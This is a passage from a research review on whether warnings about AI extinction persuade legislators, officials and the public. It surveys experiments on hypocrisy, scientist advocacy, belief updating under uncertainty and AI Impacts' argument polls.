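Both sets of experiments used volunteers from the same online marketplace. In the larger of Attari and colleagues' studies, about 40% of participants called themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 14% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative, so that study is a weaker guide to how conservative senators like Scott would respond.

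### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal, rather than simply because their words and deeds don't match. Condemning a misdeed implies that you don't commit it, so hypocrites gain a good reputation they haven't earned.

In the first of the five studies, 619 participants read about misdeeds such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of characters who condemned the misdeed, but only when they didn't know how those characters themselves behaved. In another study, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

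The most important result for AI executives is that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemn a misdeed but admit that they sometimes commit it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and criticised nobody. Admitting a different, equally serious misdeed didn't help. An executive who says "this technology could kill everyone, and my company is building it" admits doing what they warn about, so on this evidence the penalty for hypocrisy should be small.

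People may forgive a frank admission about music downloads but still be appalled by one about risking everyone's lives. Executives also tend to justify what they admit, and complicated moral positions can be unpopular. Later research by Huppert and colleagues found that admitting to a nuanced moral view can hurt a speaker more than hypocrisy does, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

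### Asking for a law

Scientists often worry that asking for anything will make them look partisan. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) tested this on 1,235 Americans. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, each participant read a short biography of an invented expert, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. Some posts only gave information, for example that carbon dioxide levels had passed 400 parts per million, while others urged action.

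Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, as when he described new evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos. Conservatives trusted him less than others did, whether or not he advocated anything, one of the researchers writes in The Conversation. A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, though, and the study didn't cover rallies, op-eds or civil disobedience.

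A scientist's credibility can depend on the subject as well as the request. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave 2,453 Americans statements by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In the figures as corrected in 2019, making a controversial proposal, rather than only giving information, lowered the scientist's credibility on flu but raised it on severe weather. It made no reliable difference on marijuana or climate change. The effect depended largely on the motives people saw in the scientist, especially whether they thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

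In a newer experiment, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed 996 Dutch adults a text by an invented professor about the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the professor gave only the facts. In the other he urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive, but they felt no more inclined to green their gardens. It is unclear whether his advocacy or his personal example made him more credible. Among people who worried little about climate change, the advocate did slightly worse than the neutral professor.

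These studies suggest that a scientist can ask for AI regulation without losing much of the public's trust. Asking for a ban on superintelligence might be an exception, as nuclear plants were, but nobody has tested it. Some advocates fear the opposite, that a mild bill makes a grave warning look insincere, and none of the studies tested that either.

### Company leaders and the charge of hype

AI executives who warn of extinction can seem insincere, like a climate researcher with a large house. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that their warnings work as advertising whether or not they intend them to. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. Serazio accepts that the danger may also be real,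 so his argument gives legislators a reason to discount executives' warnings but not to think them false.

Suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction for commercial gain is common in Washington. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of extinction above 10% in a post when the company was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that, because of the timing, many people took the post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that much of the talk looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted government to shut out competitors. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products.

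Those remarks were made to one reporter in the corridors of the Capitol, and senators who already oppose regulation have a motive to doubt people who ask for it. Two weeks earlier, Cruz had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" in a television interview, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*, so he had not dismissed the danger altogether. A legislator can distrust the executives and still back a bill, much as people who lost faith in the climate researcher mostly went on supporting the policies.

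Others in Congress take the same warnings as an admission that the technology is dangerous. "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping; help us stop this," said Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. He reasons that manufacturers don't normally call their own product deadly, so those who do probably mean it. The warnings may also lose the companies some goodwill. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials are losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly see them as a political liability. If the warnings contribute to this, they are less profitable than Serazio's argument implies.

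The companies' main reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that careful developers should be at the frontier. In RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, Coxon, who rejects this argument, says people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build AI themselves despite the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% with a careless company in the lead and 15% with a careful one, someone who sincerely fears catastrophe could reasonably join the race. But if the careful company's entry made every rival hurry and raised the chance to 25%, that person should stay out. The dispute is largely about which of these cases describes the industry.

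If the argument is right, both a sincere company and a cynical one would build AI, so building it tells legislators little about what the company's leaders believe. Choices that cost the company money would tell them more, but most of these could also be self-serving. Rules that burden every developer may protect the biggest ones, as Cruz suspects. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Anthropic has said that it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That promise becomes good evidence of sincerity only when Anthropic visibly falls behind its competitors by keeping it.

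Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Mint reports, though he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Such a pause is about the clearest costly signal an AI company could send, so dropping the commitments gave critics better evidence about the company's sincerity than its warnings did.

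An exchange in New York shows how awkward the position is. In October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, asked company representatives to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". Menin may just have wanted a figure. But *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* (Dugan) reports that she also asked the panel about a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Dwyer's answer was hard to reconcile with that remark.

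### People who gave something up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, so he probably gave up less future income than a young engineer would have. It is still hard to accuse him of hype, because he no longer has an AI product to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, took a bigger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but his refusal is still just as strong a sign of sincerity, because he made it expecting to lose them.

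Coxon's resignation is more mixed evidence of sincerity. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so he argues that he has nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Mills notes that other researchers who left over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares already. But Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A sceptic could say that frightening talk makes those shares more valuable, though he also accused OpenAI of recklessness and wants curbs that would probably lower their value. He also became famous, and his post received more than 115 million views within two days. Fame would tempt the insincere employee in the earlier example to resign, so it is another possible explanation for part of Coxon's sacrifice.

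Speaking out can also put a person's job at risk. Dugan notes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. New York's council is considering a law that would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay. Such rewards would probably bring more people forward, but companies could then point to the whistleblowers' financial motive.

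Resigning also differs from eating a mushroom, which people do for their own benefit if they think it is safe. Engineers who resign because they fear extinction are no safer afterwards, since the company carries on without them, so their resignation shows a willingness to sacrifice for others as well as a belief in the danger. Someone who believes just as strongly may stay for the salary or, like Hubinger, in the hope of making the systems safer. This weakens Scott's inference that people who truly feared for their families would stop building AI.

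Legislators probably judge whether people believe their own warnings by how they act, since the experiments found that people do this across several subjects, and senators of both parties reason this way in public. How much it affects their decisions is unknown. Attari and colleagues caution that support in a survey may not lead to political action, and cite research in which legislators responded far more to organised activists than to public opinion. The idea that giving up shares would persuade legislators, as installing solar panels persuaded neighbours, is only an analogy. The Connecticut study applies more directly to legislators who give the warnings themselves, because many of the campaign's ambassadors were local officials. It suggests that a member of Congress who warns voters about AI while owning shares in AI companies would persuade fewer of them.

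*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies. But one senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker objected to Coxon's judgement rather than his honesty, so giving up more shares would not have answered the objection.

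## How do legislators and officials treat expert evidence?

The House Democrat who said that Jacob Coxon was wrong rejected an insider's judgement, but in experiments, people in public office usually moved toward the expert evidence. Some kept their first opinion, and others seemed to overlook how uncertain the evidence was. These experiments are a better guide to how legislators respond than those on students and online workers, and three of them took place during legislators' ordinary work. However, only one of the experiments on people in public office was about AI, and none was about extinction.

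### Getting an office to click

In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total, inviting them to a webinar for state legislators. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared three kinds of email. One told a story, one offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

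Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. That difference is too small to conclude that stories work better. The ethical and economic frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff write that this was true in both parties.

These percentages are relative, so they can sound more impressive than they are. If 30 offices in 1,000 had engaged with the control email, a 34% increase would mean that about 40 engaged with a story. A similar trial gives an idea of the absolute numbers. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. The first email had these results:

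| Version of the email | Share who opened it |
|---|---|
| Data for the legislator's own state and the cost to public services | 22.8% |
| Data for the legislator's own state only | 14.8% |
| National data only | 18.5% |

Even the best version went unopened more than three quarters of the time, and it produced no more clicks on the attached policy brief or requests for advice than the others did. The differences in the table are also less certain than the large sample suggests, because the researchers sent every legislator in a state the same version to stop colleagues from comparing emails. This meant they were comparing 50 states, and the differences were no longer reliable in an analysis that allowed for this.

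Adding the costs made Democrats, but not Republicans, more likely to open the email. In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, though, Republican legislators were especially likely to call economic evidence important. Advocates who ask legislators what kind of message they prefer may therefore be misled.

The Schiffs' result is the best available evidence on how to get a legislator's attention for AI, but getting attention is only the first step in persuading someone. The control email may also have been a weak comparison, because it was about a think tank and few people want to read about one. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, and none of the stories or frames the researchers describe involved extinction. It is mildly encouraging for campaigners that a moral concern drew as much interest as an economic one. However, a story about extinction has to describe something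 that hasn't happened, unlike the story of Robert Williams's arrest.

Offices engaged more with the emails in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which suggests that legislators most welcome information when a subject is new to them. If so, the same emails might get less engagement now that AI is in the news every day. Offices also engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, so the members who most need help with a technical subject may be the hardest to reach.

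### When the evidence comes with a range

In theory, people should give more weight to more precise evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether they do. They surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level staff of government ministries. The rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. None of these groups consisted of elected politicians, but Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often rely on briefings from people like these. In that respect, the participants resemble a legislator's staffers.

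Participants first estimated how much a programme, such as school meals, would raise school enrolment. They then saw the results of two invented studies and estimated again. Some saw the results with narrow confidence intervals, some with wide ones and some with none. (A confidence interval is a range that shows how precise an estimate is.)

Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

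new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

The weight k depends on how uncertain the old belief and the study are:

k = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

Suppose an official expects school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a new study finds an increase of 4 points. If the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 6, its variance is also about 1. The weight on the study, k, is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the official should move halfway, from 2 to 3. If the interval runs from −1 to 9, the variance is about 6.5, k is 1/7.5, or 0.13, and the official should move to about 2.3. Officials who ignored the interval would move equally far in both cases.

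The participants seemed to pay less attention to the width of the interval than they should have, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect was statistically reliable in only one of the three main analyses. The answers were also erratic. Only 55% of the values of k were between 0 and 1, which means that in the other 45% of cases people moved away from the new evidence or past it.

A clearer result was that participants changed their views more when a study's results were better than they had expected than when the results were worse. If legislators do the same, they will give more weight to a scientist who lowers their estimate of the danger of extinction than to one who raises it. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants worked on development programmes and may have been hoping for good results.

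Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, even though they said they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville calculated that, after six typical studies, participants' habits in updating their beliefs would lead them to expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, when Bayes' rule gives 4.1. They would also be too sure, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

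Uncertainty had a clearer effect when money was at stake. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided funds between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the studies of cash payments had wide intervals, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. An official can therefore misjudge what a range implies for an estimate and still treat the range as a reason to spend less and study more.

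Legislators might likewise respond to doubts about AI regulation by funding AI safety research before they restrict anything. But the doubt here, as in the vaccine experiments, was about a remedy rather than a danger.

In a follow-up with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when they learned a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval. A staffer would probably also find "a survey of 2,000 researchers" easier to understand than an interval. But the sample size could mislead the staffer about extinction, because surveying more researchers measures their opinions more precisely without making their guesses more accurate.

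### Climate negotiators in Paris

Climate forecasts have more in common with extinction warnings than school enrolment does, because experts disagree about them and the danger is global. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. More than half were negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation.

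Each policymaker first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100. The researchers then showed them 30 climate models' predictions for a particular emissions path and asked for the probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path.

Most policymakers (61%) moved their answers toward the models' forecasts, and another 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly. But 18% didn't change any of their four answers. On average, people's second answers were closer to their own first answers than to the forecasts, even though the second question specified the emissions path and the first didn't.

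Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since people who know about disputes over climate models have reason to discount them. Under the rule from the school meals example, people who are surer of their first opinion should also change it less. If that official's standard deviation had been 0.5 instead of 1, k for the more precise study would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The policymakers in Paris were fairly sure of their first answers, with a median confidence of 5 on a seven-point scale.

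*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* compared the policymakers with more than 100 European business students who were about to play delegates in a simulated climate negotiation, after several months of preparation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but were less confident in them (a median of 4), and their second answers were closer to the forecasts.

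But confidence doesn't explain everything. Real negotiators were about as confident as the other policymakers in Paris but stayed further from the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been wary of giving answers that differed from their country's position. A member of Congress whose party has taken a side on AI could be equally reluctant to change position, however well a scientist presents the evidence.

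The experiment also compared three charts of the forecasts. The first showed the average and a box containing the middle 90% of the forecasts. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third showed a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the third chart, which showed all the disagreement, were more likely to move their estimates toward the forecasts, except when judging the chance of more than 4°C of warming. Policymakers found the three charts equally credible.

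A scientist could similarly show a legislator a chart of each expert's estimate of extinction risk, but it might be less reassuring. Most of the climate models' dots clustered together, whereas the experts' would range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Many of the estimates also refer to different events, so putting them on one chart would exaggerate the disagreement about extinction itself.

The type of chart made no difference to the students. A format that has no effect on students may still affect policymakers, and perhaps the reverse, which is a reason for caution about the experiments on stock tips and ball games. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the students did no better. A scientist who briefs a legislator on a range of probabilities shouldn't assume the legislator will handle them correctly.

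### From evidence to a position

People can revise an estimate without changing their minds about what to do. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) tested whether expert evidence affects policy positions by presenting local and state policymakers across the United States with established findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans better and others suited Democrats. Lee's sources include reviews of rent control and genetically engineered crops.

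Lee compared policymakers who had seen the evidence with others who hadn't, and compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Both their beliefs and their policy preferences moved toward the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

The result applies best to questions that experts have largely settled. Politicians have little excuse for ignoring experts who agree that a policy fails, but a politician who doubts a 10% chance of extinction can find well-known scientists who doubt it too. The policymakers were also answering a survey, so they could change position without having to explain the change to voters, donors or party leaders.

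In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) measured what legislators did in public. In the experiment, a staffer for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs, gave legislators individual briefings on randomly chosen bills. The briefings were technical and nonpartisan. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center in an interview that he had met about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and prepared briefings on 16 bills.

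Legislators who had received a briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to cosponsor it, which means publicly adding their names to it. As in the Schiffs' experiment, this is a relative increase, so if legislators normally cosponsored 10 of every 100 bills, they would cosponsor 16 after briefings.

The briefing pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, and legislators who heard this were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. If they had only been rewarding the caucus for its attention, their support should have risen. A single bill isn't conclusive, but this is good evidence that the content of a briefing affects how legislators respond, and it is a rare case in which expert information changed real votes.

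The briefings also divided the legislature by winning over members who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to support it. Information influenced legislators most when it came from someone similar to them, as the cheap talk model predicts. Zelizer also found that legislators trusted a group of experts with a mix of parties and ideologies. A bipartisan group of scientists might therefore persuade more legislators of the danger from AI than campaigners from one side could.

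Legislators are likely to be harder to persuade about AI extinction. Zelizer concludes that some legislators hold back from supporting bills simply because they know too little about them. For a minor veterans' bill, that may be the only obstacle, and a short briefing could remove it. A bill to restrict AI companies also faces well-funded opponents, so legislators may understand the case for it and still not support it. They would also have to believe something as strange as a machine takeover, which none of the veterans' bills required.

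### How likely, and how sure?

National security officials regularly have to act on alarming but poorly supported warnings. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden later said he was virtually certain that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had found no other parts of that programme, so he could offer the conclusion only with low confidence. That low confidence counted for more than the very high stated probability. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to bomb the site.

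Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use this case to argue that "confidence" covers three separate things. They tested all three on 223 officials, mostly US military officers, at the National War College in Washington. The officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. In the hostage scenario, for example, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The researchers then randomly varied each kind of confidence.

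| Kind of confidence | What the officials read | Equivalent in a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | Analysts have little, or a large amount of, reliable evidence | "We have arguments but no data on extinction" |
| Range of reasonable opinion | There is minimal, or significant, disagreement among the analysts | "Other experts think the risk is close to zero" |
| Responsiveness to new information | Further investigation could, or would not, change the assessment much | "We may know far more in a year" |

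Each of the three affected how the officials judged the decisions. The officials evidently distinguished how likely something was from how sure the expert was, and they could tell several kinds of doubt apart. If legislators do the same, a scientist who says "10%, but nobody really knows" gives them two pieces of information, and they may act on the second as much as on the first.

According to standard decision theory, a 60% chance should carry the same weight whether it rests on satellite photographs or a hunch. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many people think governments need solid evidence before they do harm, which is why a jury shouldn't convict someone who merely seems likely to be guilty. An AI company could make the same argument against a ban. Its critics could reply that the company should have to produce the evidence, because it is imposing a risk on others.

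Whether further study would be useful mainly affects when officials act. In late 2010, US intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. When Obama asked how likely it was that bin Laden was there, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Obama ordered a raid in the spring of 2011, after officials had run out of good ways to narrow the gap between these estimates and as delay increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave.

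Legislators face a similar choice over AI. An admission that nobody knows the odds of extinction is a reason to delay only if research is likely to show soon whether the danger is real. If the evidence won't arrive before the danger does, waiting gains legislators nothing, however uncertain the estimate.

In a related experiment, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether officials react differently to numbers and words. It found no sign that numbers encourage rash decisions, which some intelligence experts fear because a figure like 65% makes a guess look scientific. In one sample, 199 officials read either that hostages were "likely" to be in a compound or that the chance was 65%. Average support for a raid was 5.33 out of 7 with the word and 4.52 with the number, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with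 the word and 4.11 with the number. In a second sample of 208 officials, who read three different scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 on average, which could easily have been chance.

The officials may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. A legislator who hears Christiano speak of "a high risk" could make the same kind of mistake, and giving a number would correct it. But it is hard to predict what the legislator would then do. In the hostage scenario, the cautious choice was to hold back, whereas with AI, some legislators think caution means passing a law and others think it means not interfering with a valuable industry. The officials also saw probabilities of at least 50% in that scenario, so a warning of 10% might affect people differently.

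### Do officials think differently from everyone else?

Officials and ordinary people mostly reacted alike in these experiments. The officials who became more cautious when they saw numbers reacted much like the 1,458 online workers who took the same test. Vivalt and Coville found no reliable difference in how policymakers, researchers and online workers misread evidence, but they could have missed a modest difference because they tested only about 80 policymakers.

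Officials also tend to be too sure of themselves. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found widespread overconfidence, although two minutes of training improved their judgements. ScienceBlog reports that the officials were more overconfident than the ordinary citizens who volunteered for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Those volunteers chose to spend time on forecasting, so they may have been better at it than most people.

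These similarities make the experiments on the public a somewhat better guide to legislators. The Paris study is the main exception, since policymakers there were more attached to their first opinions than students were. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's survey changed their views about as readily as online workers did. This may be because the Paris negotiators had come to defend their governments' positions, while no government had a position on the survey's invented school meals programme. Legislators who haven't yet committed themselves on AI may therefore respond to evidence much as the public does, and become harder to persuade after they have taken a public stance.

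There is almost no evidence on whether legislators and their staffers react differently. Purtle and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a legislator or a staffer had opened an email, and the Schiffs also measured the behaviour of whole offices. Zelizer studied legislators themselves but didn't give staffers the same briefings for comparison. Any difference could matter for extinction warnings, since staffers often hear them first.

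### The trial that nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compared legislators' responses to more and less confident versions of the same warning, about AI or any other risk. Existing experiments either involved legislators or varied how certain the evidence was, but not both.

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | State legislative offices | Story, expert information or background; economic or ethical frame | Clicks and webinar attendance |
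| Purtle and colleagues | State legislative offices | Local data and economic costs | Opened emails, clicks and requests for advice |
| Zelizer | State legislators | Whether they heard a briefing on a bill | Cosponsorship and votes |
| Lee | Local and state policymakers | Expert findings | Beliefs and policy preferences |
| Vivalt and Coville | Development officials and researchers | Results and width of confidence intervals | Estimates and funding choices |
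| Bosetti and colleagues | Climate policymakers | How a chart displayed forecasts | Probabilities |
| Friedman and Zeckhauser | National security officials | Probability and three kinds of confidence | Judgements of security decisions |

Friedman and Zeckhauser came closest to testing how expressed confidence affects legislators' response to warnings, but their participants were officials with professional experience of uncertain intelligence. Most legislators lack that experience, and unlike those officials, they can be voted out over a decision.

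A direct trial would be difficult partly because there are so few legislators. Suppose 3% of offices would click on a hedged warning and 4% on a confident one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to send each version to about 5,300 offices, or 10,600 in all. The United States has only 7,383 state legislators. Congress has 535 voting members, so a trial there could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in opened emails from 20% to 30%. Legislators also talk to one another, and they might trust a campaigner less if they learned that he or she had told one member "certain" and another "perhaps".

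Zelizer dealt with the small number of legislators by choosing bills at random and comparing how the same legislators treated different bills. Having 75 legislators and 16 bills allowed up to 1,200 comparisons. Researchers could adapt the method by briefing legislators on several risks, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and choosing at random which ones to present confidently. The comparison would be cruder than Zelizer's because legislators already have very different views of these risks.

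A survey would be easier. Lee showed that state and local policymakers will answer questions about expert findings, and Friedman and Zeckhauser's scenarios need only a few changes to describe a warning about AI instead of a hostage rescue. Legislators could read that scientists put the chance of extinction at 5% or 20%, that the evidence is strong or weak, and that experts mostly agree or disagree. Their answers would show whether confidence matters to them separately from the stated probability, but not how they would vote.

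## Do arguments about AI extinction change ordinary listeners' minds?

Researchers have tested arguments about AI extinction on the public more often than on legislators. The arguments usually raised people's estimates of the risk a little, with the largest increases among people new to the subject. But when people chose which warning about AI would get them to act, extinction ranked last. None of the tests varied how certain the warning sounded. The results are relevant to legislators because legislators answer to the public and many are also new to the subject.

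### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised common counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing.

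*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' survey answers from before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of those 89, 54 chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

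| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move more just because they had more room to. But people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and someone whom Soares had just impressed may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, both downward. If experts were equally likely to move either way, two movers would both go down one time in four, so this is weak evidence of anything beyond the fact that none of the ten raised their estimate after an hour with Soares.

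The event had no control group of comparable people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so some of the rise could have come from something other than the arguments. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people know what answer he would like, and an anonymous poll reduces the pressure to give it but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

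The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. When researchers asked AI scientists a similar question in 2023, without telling them to assume unimpeded development, the median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. This audience started at 50%, so it had already accepted much of what a sceptical legislator would dispute. Soares was also testing his own talk, which gave him more reason than an outside researcher to hope for a rise. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves.

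Kestin and Soares measured listeners' confidence in their own estimates, rather than the speaker's confidence. On a five-point scale it rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but it could equally be overconfidence, since newcomers heard no new data that would narrow anyone's estimate of extinction. Soares gave only one talk, in one manner, so we can't tell from this event whether a more hesitant speaker would have moved the audience more or less.

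### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

An earlier, more informal test involved people who hadn't sought out the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 members of the American public in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. AI Impacts describes the method in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

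In the large round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the arguments had no effect. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the arguments had an effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, about where a control should rank, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Such ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether an argument changed anyone's mind, and campaigners have reason to be similarly cautious about compliments after a talk.

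The same caution applies to surveys that ask people how much their views have changed, because people who have just read a warning may report more change than two separate estimates would show. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. That self-reported effect looks far bigger than the one AI Impacts found.

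The form of the question also affected the answers in AI Impacts' polls. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who picked from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. Since the response format affected answers this much, a shift of 1.3 points is weak evidence that the arguments changed people's minds.

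Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control, through catastrophic tools or the speed of change, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, raised them less. This is awkward for Soares and Christiano, whose case depends on AI systems that pursue their own aims. With only around 50 people per argument, the ranking could easily look different in another sample.

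### Counterarguments and quoted probabilities

In AI Impacts' first round, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates, which puzzled the organisers. They eventually attributed this to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. Among people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. If the two directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries. In two later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

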